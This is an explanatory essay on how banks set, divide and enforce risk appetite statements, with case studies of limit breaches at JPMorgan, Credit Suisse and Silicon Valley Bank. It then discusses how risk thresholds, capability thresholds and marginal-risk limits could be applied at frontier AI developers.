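# Risk appetite statements in banking and enterprise risk management as a model for AI companies

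## How a bank sets, divides and enforces its risk appetite

A risk appetite statement is a document in which a company's board of directors states how much risk, and what kinds, the company will accept to achieve its aims. A bank's statement usually gives some amounts in money, such as the largest loss the board would accept in a severe recession, and uses words for risks that are hard to express in money, such as staff misconduct. Executives divide the amounts into limits for the bank's divisions. Risk managers, who work independently of those divisions, then compare the bank's risks with the limits.

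Researchers who study the developers of the most capable AI models are interested in risk appetite statements because those developers also accept risk, mostly without stating how much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave the example of a company that, by releasing a model, in effect accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), developers set their risk tolerance implicitly, through the safety measures they choose, and most outsiders cannot tell what level of risk those choices imply. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's safety policy scored 4% for setting a risk tolerance. *Open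 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly criticizes developers for relying mostly on capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger further safety measures), whereas older industries state a tolerable level of risk.

### Where the practice came from

The terms "risk appetite" and "risk tolerance" predate the 2008 financial crisis. Ramamoorti and Stover trace them in *Risk Consumption* to a 2004 framework for enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks together instead of department by department. The framework came from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a voluntary private body sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives (COSO, 2020). COSO wrote for organisations of all kinds, including hospitals and universities.

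Deloitte's *Risk appetite in the financial services industry* says that banks had little reason to think about risk appetite while times were good. After banks made losses in the 2008 crisis, supervisors from seven countries interviewed large financial firms and had twenty of them assess their own risk management. The resulting report, the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), concluded that some boards and senior managers had failed to set, measure and keep to an acceptable level of risk. Several senior managers admitted that their firm had taken different risks from the ones its board believed it was taking. The supervisors also thought that the firms had rated themselves too generously.

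Interviews after a disaster can establish that boards were uninformed, but not that a written statement would have saved any firm. Rittenberg and Martens (2012) went further in *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*, a guide that COSO commissioned, writing that a risk appetite built into firms' activities could have preserved a considerable amount of capital. But the costs they list, from the financial crisis to the Icelandic volcano that grounded air travel in 2010, are costs of unmanaged risk and don't show how much a statement would save.

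The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and international standard setters, found in 2011 that few institutions had a risk appetite framework they could measure and act on. A review in February 2013 asked for guidance and common terms, and the FSB published its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) that November. In announcing the principles, the FSB (2013) pointed to the significant weaknesses in risk governance that many institutions had shown during the financial crisis. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began a programme of "heightened expectations" for large banks in 2010 and turned it into formal guidelines in 2014 (OCC, 2025). Under those guidelines, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises them, a large bank should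 have a formal risk governance framework based on a written risk appetite statement.

### Capacity, appetite, limit and profile

A hypothetical bank illustrates how the FSB's terms differ. It holds $13bn of capital, and its regulator requires at least $10bn. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

*Risk capacity* is the most risk a bank can take with its present resources without breaching its constraints. The Financial Stability Board counts capital and liquidity rules as constraints, along with the bank's technical systems, its expertise and its obligations to depositors and other customers. On capital alone, the invented bank has a capacity of $3bn, because a larger loss would take it below the required $10bn.

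*Risk appetite* is the total level and types of risk the bank is willing to take, within that capacity, to meet its objectives. The invented bank's board accepts a loss of $1.5bn in a severe stress, which would leave $11.5bn of capital. It deliberately sets its appetite below the bank's capacity. Deloitte advises boards to keep such a buffer and describes one way to arrive at the figure. The board picks the credit rating it wants, finds the range of capital ratios that goes with it, and converts the bottom of that range into the largest loss the bank could sustain.

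A *risk limit* is a measurable share of the bank's risk appetite that executives allocate to a business line, a subsidiary or a type of risk. The *risk profile* is an estimate of the risk the bank carries at a given moment, measured with and without any protection it has bought. If risk managers estimate today that a severe stress would cost the bank $1.2bn, that figure is its risk profile, and it is within the appetite.

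This list omits "risk tolerance", which COSO keeps separate from appetite and uses for the acceptable variation in performance around a specific objective. Rittenberg and Martens describe a financial company whose appetite for loan losses is 0.25% of its loans, and which expects serious corrective action once losses pass 0.28%. The range between those two figures is its tolerance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) dropped the word because writers used appetite, tolerance and limit with slightly different meanings. Deloitte likewise found five meanings of "tolerance" in use, one of them close to the FSB's "capacity" and another identical to "appetite". Writers on AI mostly use it for the highest acceptable level of risk, which differs from COSO's meaning.

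### What the board approves

The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft the risk appetite statement with the board, which must approve it. At some institutions, however, senior managers approved the statement and the board only "noted" it. The Financial Stability Board observed that boards that approve the statement tend to understand it better, but this may be because attentive boards are more likely to insist on a vote.

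The FSB wants the statement to set a maximum for each material risk and for the whole bank, in measures that executives can divide and add together. It should also record the assumptions behind the business plan at the time, because a loss figure means little without them. Rittenberg and Martens accept that some organisations can use "low", "medium" and "high", but they warn that such words are hard to put into practice. Their more precise example is a limit of a 10% chance of losing more than a set number of dollars in pursuit of a given objective.

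Some risks cannot be quantified in that way. The FSB mentions reputation, misconduct, money laundering and unethical practices. For these it asks for a written explanation of why the bank takes or avoids the risk, and a boundary or indicator that staff can monitor. The invented bank might declare that it will not knowingly handle criminal money, and track how many customer checks are overdue. This count does not measure the risk of laundering, but the board can ask for an explanation if it doubles.

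A risk appetite stated in words can also be flawed in ways that figures would not reveal. Rittenberg and Martens describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines cost less than compliance. It had a high appetite for fines but had not properly considered that the government could shut it down.

Before 2008, the part most commonly missing from risk appetite statements was a plan for responding to a loss of capital or a broken limit. The Senior Supervisors Group found that statements often had none. Firms rarely showed their boards how much capital would remain after a loss of the size they were measuring, or what management could do to rebuild it.

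### Limits that add up to more than the appetite

Once the board has approved the $1.5bn, executives divide it among the invented bank's three units by limiting each unit's estimated loss in a severe stress. The limits are $0.9bn for mortgages, $0.6bn for business lending and $0.4bn for trading. They sum to $1.9bn, more than the board approved, because the executives assume that the three units will not all have their worst year at once. If the limits summed to only $1.5bn, some of the appetite would go unused in most years.

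How much this assumption carries becomes clear from a common formula for combining losses, which treats them like standard deviations. If every pair of units has the same correlation ρ, the combined loss in billions is

√(0.9² + 0.6² + 0.4² + 2ρ(0.9×0.6 + 0.9×0.4 + 0.6×0.4)) = √(1.33 + 2.28ρ).

The combined figure is about $1.15bn with no correlation, almost exactly $1.5bn with a correlation of 0.4, and $1.9bn, the plain sum, with perfect correlation. So the board's figure holds only if the correlation stays at or below roughly 0.4, and the statement the directors approved may not mention that number.

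If house prices collapse, households stop paying their mortgages, the shops and builders that depended on them default on their business loans, and the trading desk's bonds turn out to be bundles of similar loans. Each unit loses exactly its limit, so no unit head has broken a rule, but the bank has lost $0.4bn more than its board agreed to.

| What happens | Loss | Capital left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
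| Units lose as the executives assumed | $1.5bn | $11.5bn | At the appetite |
| All three lose their full limit together | $1.9bn | $11.1bn | Over the appetite, within capacity |
| The same, with losses 60% worse than estimated | $3.04bn | $9.96bn | Below the required capital |

The last row is there because a limit restricts an *estimate* of loss, which the real loss may not match. Many firms conceded to the Senior Supervisors Group that a standard measure, conditional value-at-risk (the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases), did not produce extreme enough outcomes when they used volatilities and correlations from a short, recent period. Correlations measured over a calm decade are low, which allows bigger limits.

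Banks usually address this with stress tests. Risk managers choose a scenario, such as house prices falling by a third amid high unemployment, and work out what each unit would lose. The same event causes all the losses, so they move together and nobody has to guess ρ. The Financial Stability Board asks for such tests across the whole institution as well as for single subsidiaries and risks. It also tells banks to consider, when they set limits, how risks in different business lines might compound one another. The method is only as good as the scenario. Rittenberg and Martens suggest that boards with a clear appetite for mortgage securities would probably have asked, before the crisis, what would happen if mortgages failed systematically. They may be right, but that question is easier to think of in hindsight.

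If the test shows a joint loss of $1.9bn, the invented board has three options. It can cut every limit by about a fifth, to $0.71bn, $0.47bn and $0.32bn, and give up some lending in ordinary years. It can raise the appetite to $1.9bn and accept a thinner cushion of $1.1bn above the regulatory minimum. Or it can leave both the limits and the appetite unchanged because it considers such a collapse too unlikely, provided it makes that choice knowingly. Many boards before 2008 could not have done so, because few, according to the Senior Supervisors Group, were willing to express the sum of their limits as an overall appetite for the firm.

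### Monitoring, breaches and pay

The chief risk officer's staff monitor the limits independently of the people who earn the money. Many banks add a warning level below the hard limit; Deloitte gives the example of a review that starts when a measure comes within 20% of the limit. In the invented bank, the warnings would go off at $0.72bn, $0.48bn and $0.32bn. Those add up to $1.52bn, so if the three units lose money together, they will have used up the whole appetite by the time they all reach their warning levels.

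A bank needs current figures to monitor its risks, and after 2008 these were often lacking. Many firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that they could not add up their exposures to other financial institutions within hours, because mergers had left them with incompatible systems and staff compiled much of the data by hand.

A unit can breach its risk limit without changing its positions. Suppose markets turn volatile and the trading unit's estimated stress loss on its existing positions climbs from $0.35bn to $0.45bn. Under the Financial Stability Board's scheme, the head of trading must promptly tell the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer tells the chief executive and the board if the breach is material and threatens the bank's overall risk appetite. The chief executive also needs a policy for telling the supervisor about serious breaches, and the board has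 to make sure that someone acts on the breach.

The action may be to sell or hedge positions, or to raise the limit. The FSB permits a higher limit where the total stays within the appetite, for instance when the bank moves unused room from one unit to another. Here, mortgages could easily give up $0.05bn. A rigid scheme would force the bank to sell at a bad time without making it safer. But flexibility also lets a manager end a breach just by raising the limit, and managers at real banks have done so.

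Managers' willingness to stay within the risk appetite depends a good deal on how they are paid. Before the crisis, many firms set the bonus pool as a percentage of net revenue, without deducting the cost of capital and funding. A trader on those terms gains from any risk that brings in revenue and bears none of that cost. One firm in the Senior Supervisors Group's review discovered that it had more than 150 separate pay plans. The FSB therefore wants the risk appetite built into pay, and makes both the chief financial officer and the board responsible for this. By 2009, firms had begun to give risk officers a say in bonuses, defer payment for longer and add terms for taking money back. Some firms that had come through the crisis comparatively well saw little need to change, and argued that cautious pay would make it harder to compete for staff.

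### Audit and supervision

Bankers speak of three lines of defence: the business units that take the risk, the independent risk managers, and internal audit. The auditors check whether staff spotted and reported breaches properly and whether the techniques for measuring risk are sound, then report their findings to the board. In the invented bank, an auditor should find and question numbers such as the correlation of 0.4.

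The Financial Stability Board asks supervisors to make sure that a bank's board did not "rubber stamp" management's proposals, by reading board minutes or by talking to directors and managers. It also suggests asking how the risk appetite has affected the bank's decisions. This second test is harder to pass, because a secretary can exaggerate the board's debate in the minutes, but turning down an acquisition that does not fit the risk appetite has a visible effect on the business.

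American supervisors are now narrowing this kind of scrutiny. On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised standards that direct examiners to material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The regulators contrasted these risks with process and documentation concerns, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Thin board minutes look like a documentation concern, so an examiner who suspects the board of rubber-stamping may find it harder to object until the risk is large. The OCC also issued a final rule in April 2026 that prohibits regulators from using reputation risk, one of the risks the FSB had wanted every statement to address.

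The OCC has also proposed applying its risk governance guidelines only to banks with at least $700bn in assets, up from $50bn. It would keep the power to include smaller banks that it considers highly complex or unusually risky. According to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026), the change would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. In early September 2026 the change was not yet on the agency's list of final rules.

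The European Central Bank (ECB) has decided to replace its draft guide on governance and risk culture with a report on good practices, due in the first quarter of 2027. In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Elderson (2026), the vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote that the report will draw on the ECB's work on banks' risk appetite frameworks. He added that supervisors should not react just because a bank departs from a guide, but should discuss the underlying risk with the bank.

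## What happened when banks exceeded their own limits

A risk limit restrains a bank only if it covers the right risk, staff estimate that risk honestly, and somebody acts when the estimate exceeds the limit. JPMorgan Chase in 2012, Credit Suisse in 2021 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 all exceeded their own limits well before the losses they became known for. Investigators later read the banks' internal emails and risk reports and documented in unusual detail who knew about the breaches and what they did.

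### JPMorgan Chase and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350bn of the bank's surplus deposits. From 2006 it also traded credit derivatives, contracts that work much like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. Its London traders took positions so large that the press wrote about a "London Whale". According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the net face value of the portfolio grew from $4bn to $51bn during 2011 and to $157bn by the end of March 2012.

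JPMorgan limited the office's value at risk, an estimate, based on past price movements, of the most a portfolio should lose over a set period at a chosen level of confidence. The bank used one day and roughly 95% confidence, so it expected a larger loss on about five trading days in every hundred. The limit was $95m for the office and $125m for the whole bank. On 16 January 2012 the credit trades pushed value at risk over both limits, and it stayed there for four days.

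Senior managers knew at once, because breach notices went to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the bank's operating committee. On 20 January the office's chief risk officer told the bank's chief risk officer that the most important remedy was a new model, which would cut the estimate for the credit portfolio by 44%. Three days later Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140m, each replying "I approve" to the request. Dimon later said that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk managers. The bank approved the new model on 30 January. For the same positions on the same day, the old model gave the office a value at risk of $132m and the new one $66m.

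The bank had a reasonable case for changing the model, which seems to have overstated risk in ordinary markets. Patrick Hagan, who designed the replacement, pointed out that none of the bank's losses in the previous year had exceeded the old model's figure, when about a dozen should have. But Hagan worked with the traders, had never designed a value-at-risk model before, and had to enter the data into spreadsheets by hand. JPMorgan later found calculation errors in the new model, one of which had probably halved the volatility it used.

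Even a sound new model would have required a lower limit. If a model halves every estimate, a $95m limit allows positions that the old model would have put at $190m. Someone at the bank recommended cutting the limit to $70m, which would still have been looser than the original because it equals $140m under the old model, but the bank did not make the cut. The old model would have shown the office in continuous breach from mid-January, whereas under the new one it stayed within its limit until the bank withdrew the model in May.

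The office used five kinds of risk limit and loss warning, and it exceeded them more than 330 times between January and April. In late February, a separate model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3bn in a year of severe stress. The office's chief market risk officer wrote in an email that the numbers looked like "garbage", and later said he meant they were unreliable. The portfolio lost at least $6.2bn in 2012. The near match is partly coincidence, since the model estimated a worst case and did not forecast the year, but the estimate still deserved serious attention.

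Traders also valued positions at favourable prices, which made their losses look $512m smaller by the end of March. The same market risk officer told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his job was to describe risks, and that enforcing limits was up to the head of the office. The bank's supervisor, the OCC, received the breach reports on time, but the subcommittee found no evidence that the agency had asked any questions about the trading behind them.

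### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Credit Suisse sold it swaps under which the bank paid Archegos when certain shares rose and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. The bank could hedge against changes in the share prices, but it could still lose money if prices dropped sharply and Archegos could not pay. Its main protection was margin, the collateral that Archegos handed over at the start of each swap.

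In 2019 the bank cut its standard margin on Archegos's swaps to 7.5%, from an average of about 20%, after Archegos said that a competitor charged less. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller share of the position as the shares rose. On a $100m swap, Archegos would post $7.5m. If the shares doubled, the bank would pay Archegos the gain, and the same $7.5m would cover only 3.75% of a $200m position.

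Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), commissioned by its board, describes two limits that the bank's credit risk managers had set for Archegos. The first was $20m of "potential exposure", an estimate at 95% confidence of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. The second was an estimated loss of $250m in a stress scenario. Archegos exceeded both for most of the year before it collapsed.

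| Date | Estimate | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure above $200m | $20m | Risk managers asked the business side if it was comfortable with the margin; it was |
| July 2020 | Stress loss of $828m | $250m | Staff discussed a new margin system but never introduced it |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure just under $530m | $20m | The business side pressed for a milder stress scenario |
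| September 2020 | Stress loss nearly $500m in the milder scenario | $250m | A committee asked to hear of any changes |
| Early 2021 | Still above both limits | Raised to $50m and $500m | The bank asked for $750m more margin and got $500m |

The milder scenario, "Bad Week", replaced one called "Severe Equity Crash". Risk managers accepted it after the business side argued that Archegos held large, easily traded stocks and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. They raised the potential exposure limit to $50m just after downgrading Archegos to a credit rating for which the bank's own guidance allowed $10m.

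Staff distrusted the potential exposure figures for all clients because the bank had changed its method of calculation in January 2020. But they also tolerated breaches of the stress limit, which that distrust doesn't explain. A better explanation is that they feared losing the client. When risk managers suggested asking for another $1bn of margin, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

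Credit Suisse's head of equities and its investment bank's chief risk officer attended the committee that discussed Archegos in September 2020 and on 8 March 2021. At the March meeting, the committee decided to move Archegos to stricter margin terms within weeks or, if that failed, to ask it for $250m. Terms that the bank had already sent to Archegos would have required about $1.3bn immediately. Archegos ignored those terms, and between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4bn of excess collateral at its request. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before 24 March. Archegos defaulted two days later, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5bn.

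Fortune (2021) reported that the bank dismissed nine people, cancelled or took back $70m in bonuses and raised 1.7bn Swiss francs by selling new shares. The investigators found no fraud by its staff and concluded that the risk systems had worked well enough to identify the danger.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took large, mostly uninsured deposits from companies backed by venture capital and put much of the money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. To limit this risk, it capped how far its "economic value of equity" (the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities) could fall if rates moved by a given amount. The bank had broken its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the bank's failure.

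The bank's risk appetite statement left this measure out. Its only interest-rate measure was the effect on interest income over twelve months if rates gradually *fell* by one percentage point, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew. Federal Reserve examiners could see the breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. Supervisors also noted a breach in an internal report for the last quarter of 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

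In April 2022 managers dealt with the breach by assuming that deposits would stay at the bank for longer, which reduced the risk on paper. Duration is roughly the percentage by which the value of an asset or liability falls when rates rise by one percentage point. Suppose a bank has $100bn of assets with a duration of 4 and $90bn of deposits with a duration of 1. If rates rise by one point, the value of its assets falls by $4bn and the value of its deposits falls by $0.9bn, so its economic value falls by $3.1bn. If managers now assume a deposit duration of 3, the value of the deposits falls by $2.7bn and the calculated loss is only $1.3bn, even though the bank has sold no bonds.

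The assumption was not necessarily dishonest, because some depositors do leave money in low-interest accounts for years. But Silicon Valley Bank's deposits had grown quickly and recently, it had little historical data, and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money. From March 2022 the bank removed hedges that protected its income against rising rates, because it was more worried about rates falling. The breaches soon returned. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a plan to restructure its balance sheet. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money the next day, and the bank failed on 10 March.

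Supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021 despite repeatedly noting weaknesses in its risk management, partly because profits were good, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate Banking Committee that virtually all the corrections supervisors requested concerned processes, including procedures for setting and monitoring internal limits, and that none addressed the bank's actual liquidity risk. Their one formal finding on interest rates in 2022, issued in November, fits his description. It criticised the bank's simulations as unreliable, when the more urgent matter was how much the bank stood to lose.

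### Limit, measurement or response

Better limits would probably have helped at two of the three banks. JPMorgan's investment bank restricted how much of any one instrument its traders could hold, but the Chief Investment Office had no such rule for the same instruments. If Silicon Valley Bank's risk appetite statement had included a limit on economic value, every director would at least have learned of the breaches. At Credit Suisse, another limit would probably have added little, because staff were already tolerating an exposure more than 25 times the limit they had.

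All three banks mismeasured their risk, though not always because someone wanted a lower number. Credit Suisse's standard stress scenarios applied the same shock across the whole market, so they missed the danger of a client with a few enormous holdings. They also overstated the protection from the bets against broad share indices that Archegos had added as an offset.

The cases are most alike in how people responded: in each bank, they found it easier to change the model, the scenario or the limit than to reduce the position. The subcommittee therefore recommended investigating both breaches of limits and any new model that substantially lowers measured risk. Credit Suisse introduced strict deadlines for ending breaches. A deadline helps only if managers can't meet it by raising the limit, so somebody who doesn't earn money from the position has to decide whether to raise it. Independent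 approval was not enough at JPMorgan, because the chief executive and the chief risk officer approved the increase without looking into the trades.

### Do stronger risk controls make banks safer?

We cannot tell from three disasters how often limits work, because nobody commissions an inquiry into a trade that a limit stopped. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013) covered a broader group of 36 banks and broker-dealers, which their national supervisors graded in seven areas. The supervisors judged that 78% met all the criteria for the board's responsibilities, but only 53% met all those for the risk management function. That latter share was 60% in advanced economies and 36% in emerging and developing ones.

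Most of the firms found risk appetite frameworks challenging. Some had used one for years and could name decisions it had influenced, such as simplifying their operations. Others had little more than an outline. The firms also treated breaches differently. Some let a business line exceed its limit as long as the whole firm stayed within its appetite, while others allowed no exceptions. Few had tied staff assessments to their main risk objectives.

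These grades describe practices, and the review did not test whether firms with better grades later lost less. According to the review, the firms that the financial crisis hurt most had improved their governance most, so a simple comparison of grades and losses could make good governance look like a cause of losses.

Ellul and Yerramilli addressed part of this problem in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) by measuring controls before the outcomes. They scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, based on signs such as the chief risk officer's seniority and pay. Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less risk of extreme losses during it. This is better evidence than the inquiries can give, but the risk officer deserves less of the credit if cautious directors both paid the officer well and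 avoided reckless loans, which may have happened. The study also did not isolate the effect of a written risk appetite statement.

### Two objections to the idea of a risk appetite

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that the concept of risk appetite is itself flawed, as well as poorly enforced. In his view, a firm's willingness to take risk emerges from continual dealings between the people who work there, so it has no single appetite that its board can fix in advance. He also argued that formal risk management produces a trail of documents that suits auditors but gives a poor picture of how firms depend on one another.

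Much of Power's argument fits Archegos. The limits at Credit Suisse moved as traders, risk managers and the client bargained. They covered only the bank's own exposure, although its analyst had begun to worry that Archegos held the same shares through other banks. On 25 March 2021 Archegos told its lenders that it had $120bn of positions and only $9bn to $10bn of its own money left. The best reply to Power is that bargaining needs a fixed reference point. Without the $20m limit, nobody could have pointed out how far the bank had drifted, and the analysts who objected would have had only their own unease to cite.

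Norman Marks, a former chief audit executive who writes about risk management, argues that a risk appetite statement the board approves once a year does little to help a manager make a decision today. He also argues that different kinds of risk can't be added into one meaningful amount, and that managers should weigh each risk against its possible reward. Marks is right that a board's total is of little use on a trading desk, which is why banks divide it into limits. His advice to weigh risk against reward is harder to follow when the reward is visible and the risk is an estimate that colleagues want to lower. Credit Suisse had earned $6.9m in total from its relationship with another fund, Malachite. When Malachite defaulted in March 2020, the bank lost $214m, far more than the limits it had set for the fund. That same spring, Archegos began regularly breaching the potential exposure limit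 Credit Suisse had set for it.

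## How a stated risk level would work at an AI developer

When a bank loses money, its owners' capital takes the first loss. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm, and the model's developer may lose nothing. Koessler and colleagues' 2024 proposal addresses harm to such outsiders, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to society. It leaves out the company's own financial, legal and reputational risks, which take up most of a bank's risk appetite statement.

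### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the American aviation regulator wants failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers further safety measures. Capability thresholds are easier to apply because developers can test what a model can do, but can't directly test how likely a criminal is to cause harm with it.

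A highly capable model can still pose little risk if few criminals have access to it or if their targets have good defences. According to Koessler and colleagues, developers tended to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm without asking how likely that was, which can make capability thresholds inconsistent or too strict. For example, a developer might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. Risk thresholds can express both risks in expected deaths or dollars, so that developers can compare them.

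A developer can use a risk threshold directly, much as a bank uses a limit. Before a major decision, such as releasing a model, the developer estimates the risk and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again. A developer can also use the threshold indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. It draws up a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm, and works out what ability would push the risk over the threshold. Staff then test for that ability.

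Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend the indirect use, with the direct comparison as an additional check. In both cases they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not yet to determine them. A company that crosses one might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or commission more tests from outsiders. The company could keep a capability threshold that seems too lax by its own estimates if it had good reasons to distrust those estimates. This exception calls for caution, because staff at Credit Suisse also had good reasons to distrust some of their figures.

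Experts seem to share this caution. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that risk thresholds should inform release decisions averaged 1.22, while a strict rule against releasing any model that exceeds a threshold averaged exactly 0. The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may have encouraged respondents to assume that they were.

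### An invented developer

Suppose a developer decides that a new model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1bn. Without the model, criminals make 20 serious attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and 5% of the successes cost that much. The expected number of such attacks is

20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year,

or about one a century. (For numbers this small, the expected number of attacks is almost the same as the chance of at least one.) The developer estimates that the model would raise the success rate to 1.2%, which gives 20 × 0.012 × 0.05 = 0.012. The model therefore adds 0.002, twice the threshold. If safeguards halve the rise, so that 1.1% of attempts succeed, the model adds 0.001 and the developer can release it.

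To set a capability threshold, the developer starts from the stated risk level and calculates how much a model could raise criminals' success rate without exceeding it. If there are 20 attempts and 5% of successes are costly, the success rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. Security experts then judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it could help criminals that much. For later models, staff only need to test for those tasks, as long as the assumptions about criminals still hold.

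| Assumption changed | Added yearly risk | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | Twice as high |
| Safeguards halve the rise in success | 0.001 | Equal |
| 1% of successes cost over $1bn | 0.0004 | Less than half |
| 20% of successes cost over $1bn | 0.008 | Eight times as high |
| Attempts also rise, from 20 to 25 | 0.005 | Five times as high |

If the developer knows only that the share of costly successes lies between 1% and 20%, its estimate ranges from below the threshold to above it. Working backwards leaves the same uncertainty. The permitted rise in the success rate could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.5 percentage points, so experts could defend both a lenient capability threshold and a very strict one.

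The last row matters because AI also makes attacks easier to attempt, which a developer would miss if it considered only the success rate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, describe how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month.

### Adding the safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos and colleagues, extends the method to safeguards. It translates a developer's risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept, into pairs of measurements. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, usually a score on a capability test. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how many times a month users trick the model into giving forbidden help. Once the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator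 must reach a certain level too. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, requires a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500m in damage below 1%.

Any two of a developer's risk tolerance, its model's capability and its safeguards determine the third. Without safeguards, the hypothetical model would raise criminals' success rate by 0.2 percentage points, so the safeguards must remove half of that increase to meet the 0.1-point tolerance. If its successor would raise the rate by 0.4 points, the safeguards must remove three-quarters. A developer that cannot reduce the risk enough has to pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so developers control those risks mainly by limiting their models' capabilities.

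They also describe the tolerance as a budget. A company that wants its model to excel at programming could allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks, much as a bank divides its risk appetite among business lines. But banks can add up their losses in money. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that AI developers' policies mostly judge each risk separately, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

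### Where the level comes from

A bank's risk capacity limits its risk appetite. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes an international standard that offers other organisations a similar measure, but it would be the wrong measure for an AI developer. A company with $50bn in cash could survive a lawsuit over a $1bn cyberattack, but its wealth does not make the attack any more acceptable to the victims. The developer's risk level therefore has to be based on something other than its finances. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries have mainly used three methods to set such levels.

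Some regulators compare a risk with those people already accept, such as driving, or with those of a competing technology, as American nuclear regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. The comparison with driving is weak for AI, because drivers choose the risk and get the benefit, while the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. The experts in the survey were neutral about this method on average (−0.02).

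Most regulators have copied limits from other industries or countries, so many have settled on the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. But the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. With a 100,000-fold difference between the two, a developer could choose almost any level and cite a precedent. Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000, so the limit becomes 10,000 times stricter when deaths increase 100 times.

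Cost-benefit analysis is rarer. Maritime regulators used company revenues to estimate aviation's benefit to society per death it causes, then applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries. Koessler and colleagues still think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, because AI's benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

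The decision can also depend on the cost of safety measures. Many industries use two thresholds. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Britain's nuclear regulator sets the upper threshold at a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for a member of the public, and the lower one at 1 in a million.

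### Marginal risk

The invented threshold limits *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. A limit of 0.001 on total risk would be useless, because criminals already create ten times that risk without the model. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cybercrime. They want developers to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

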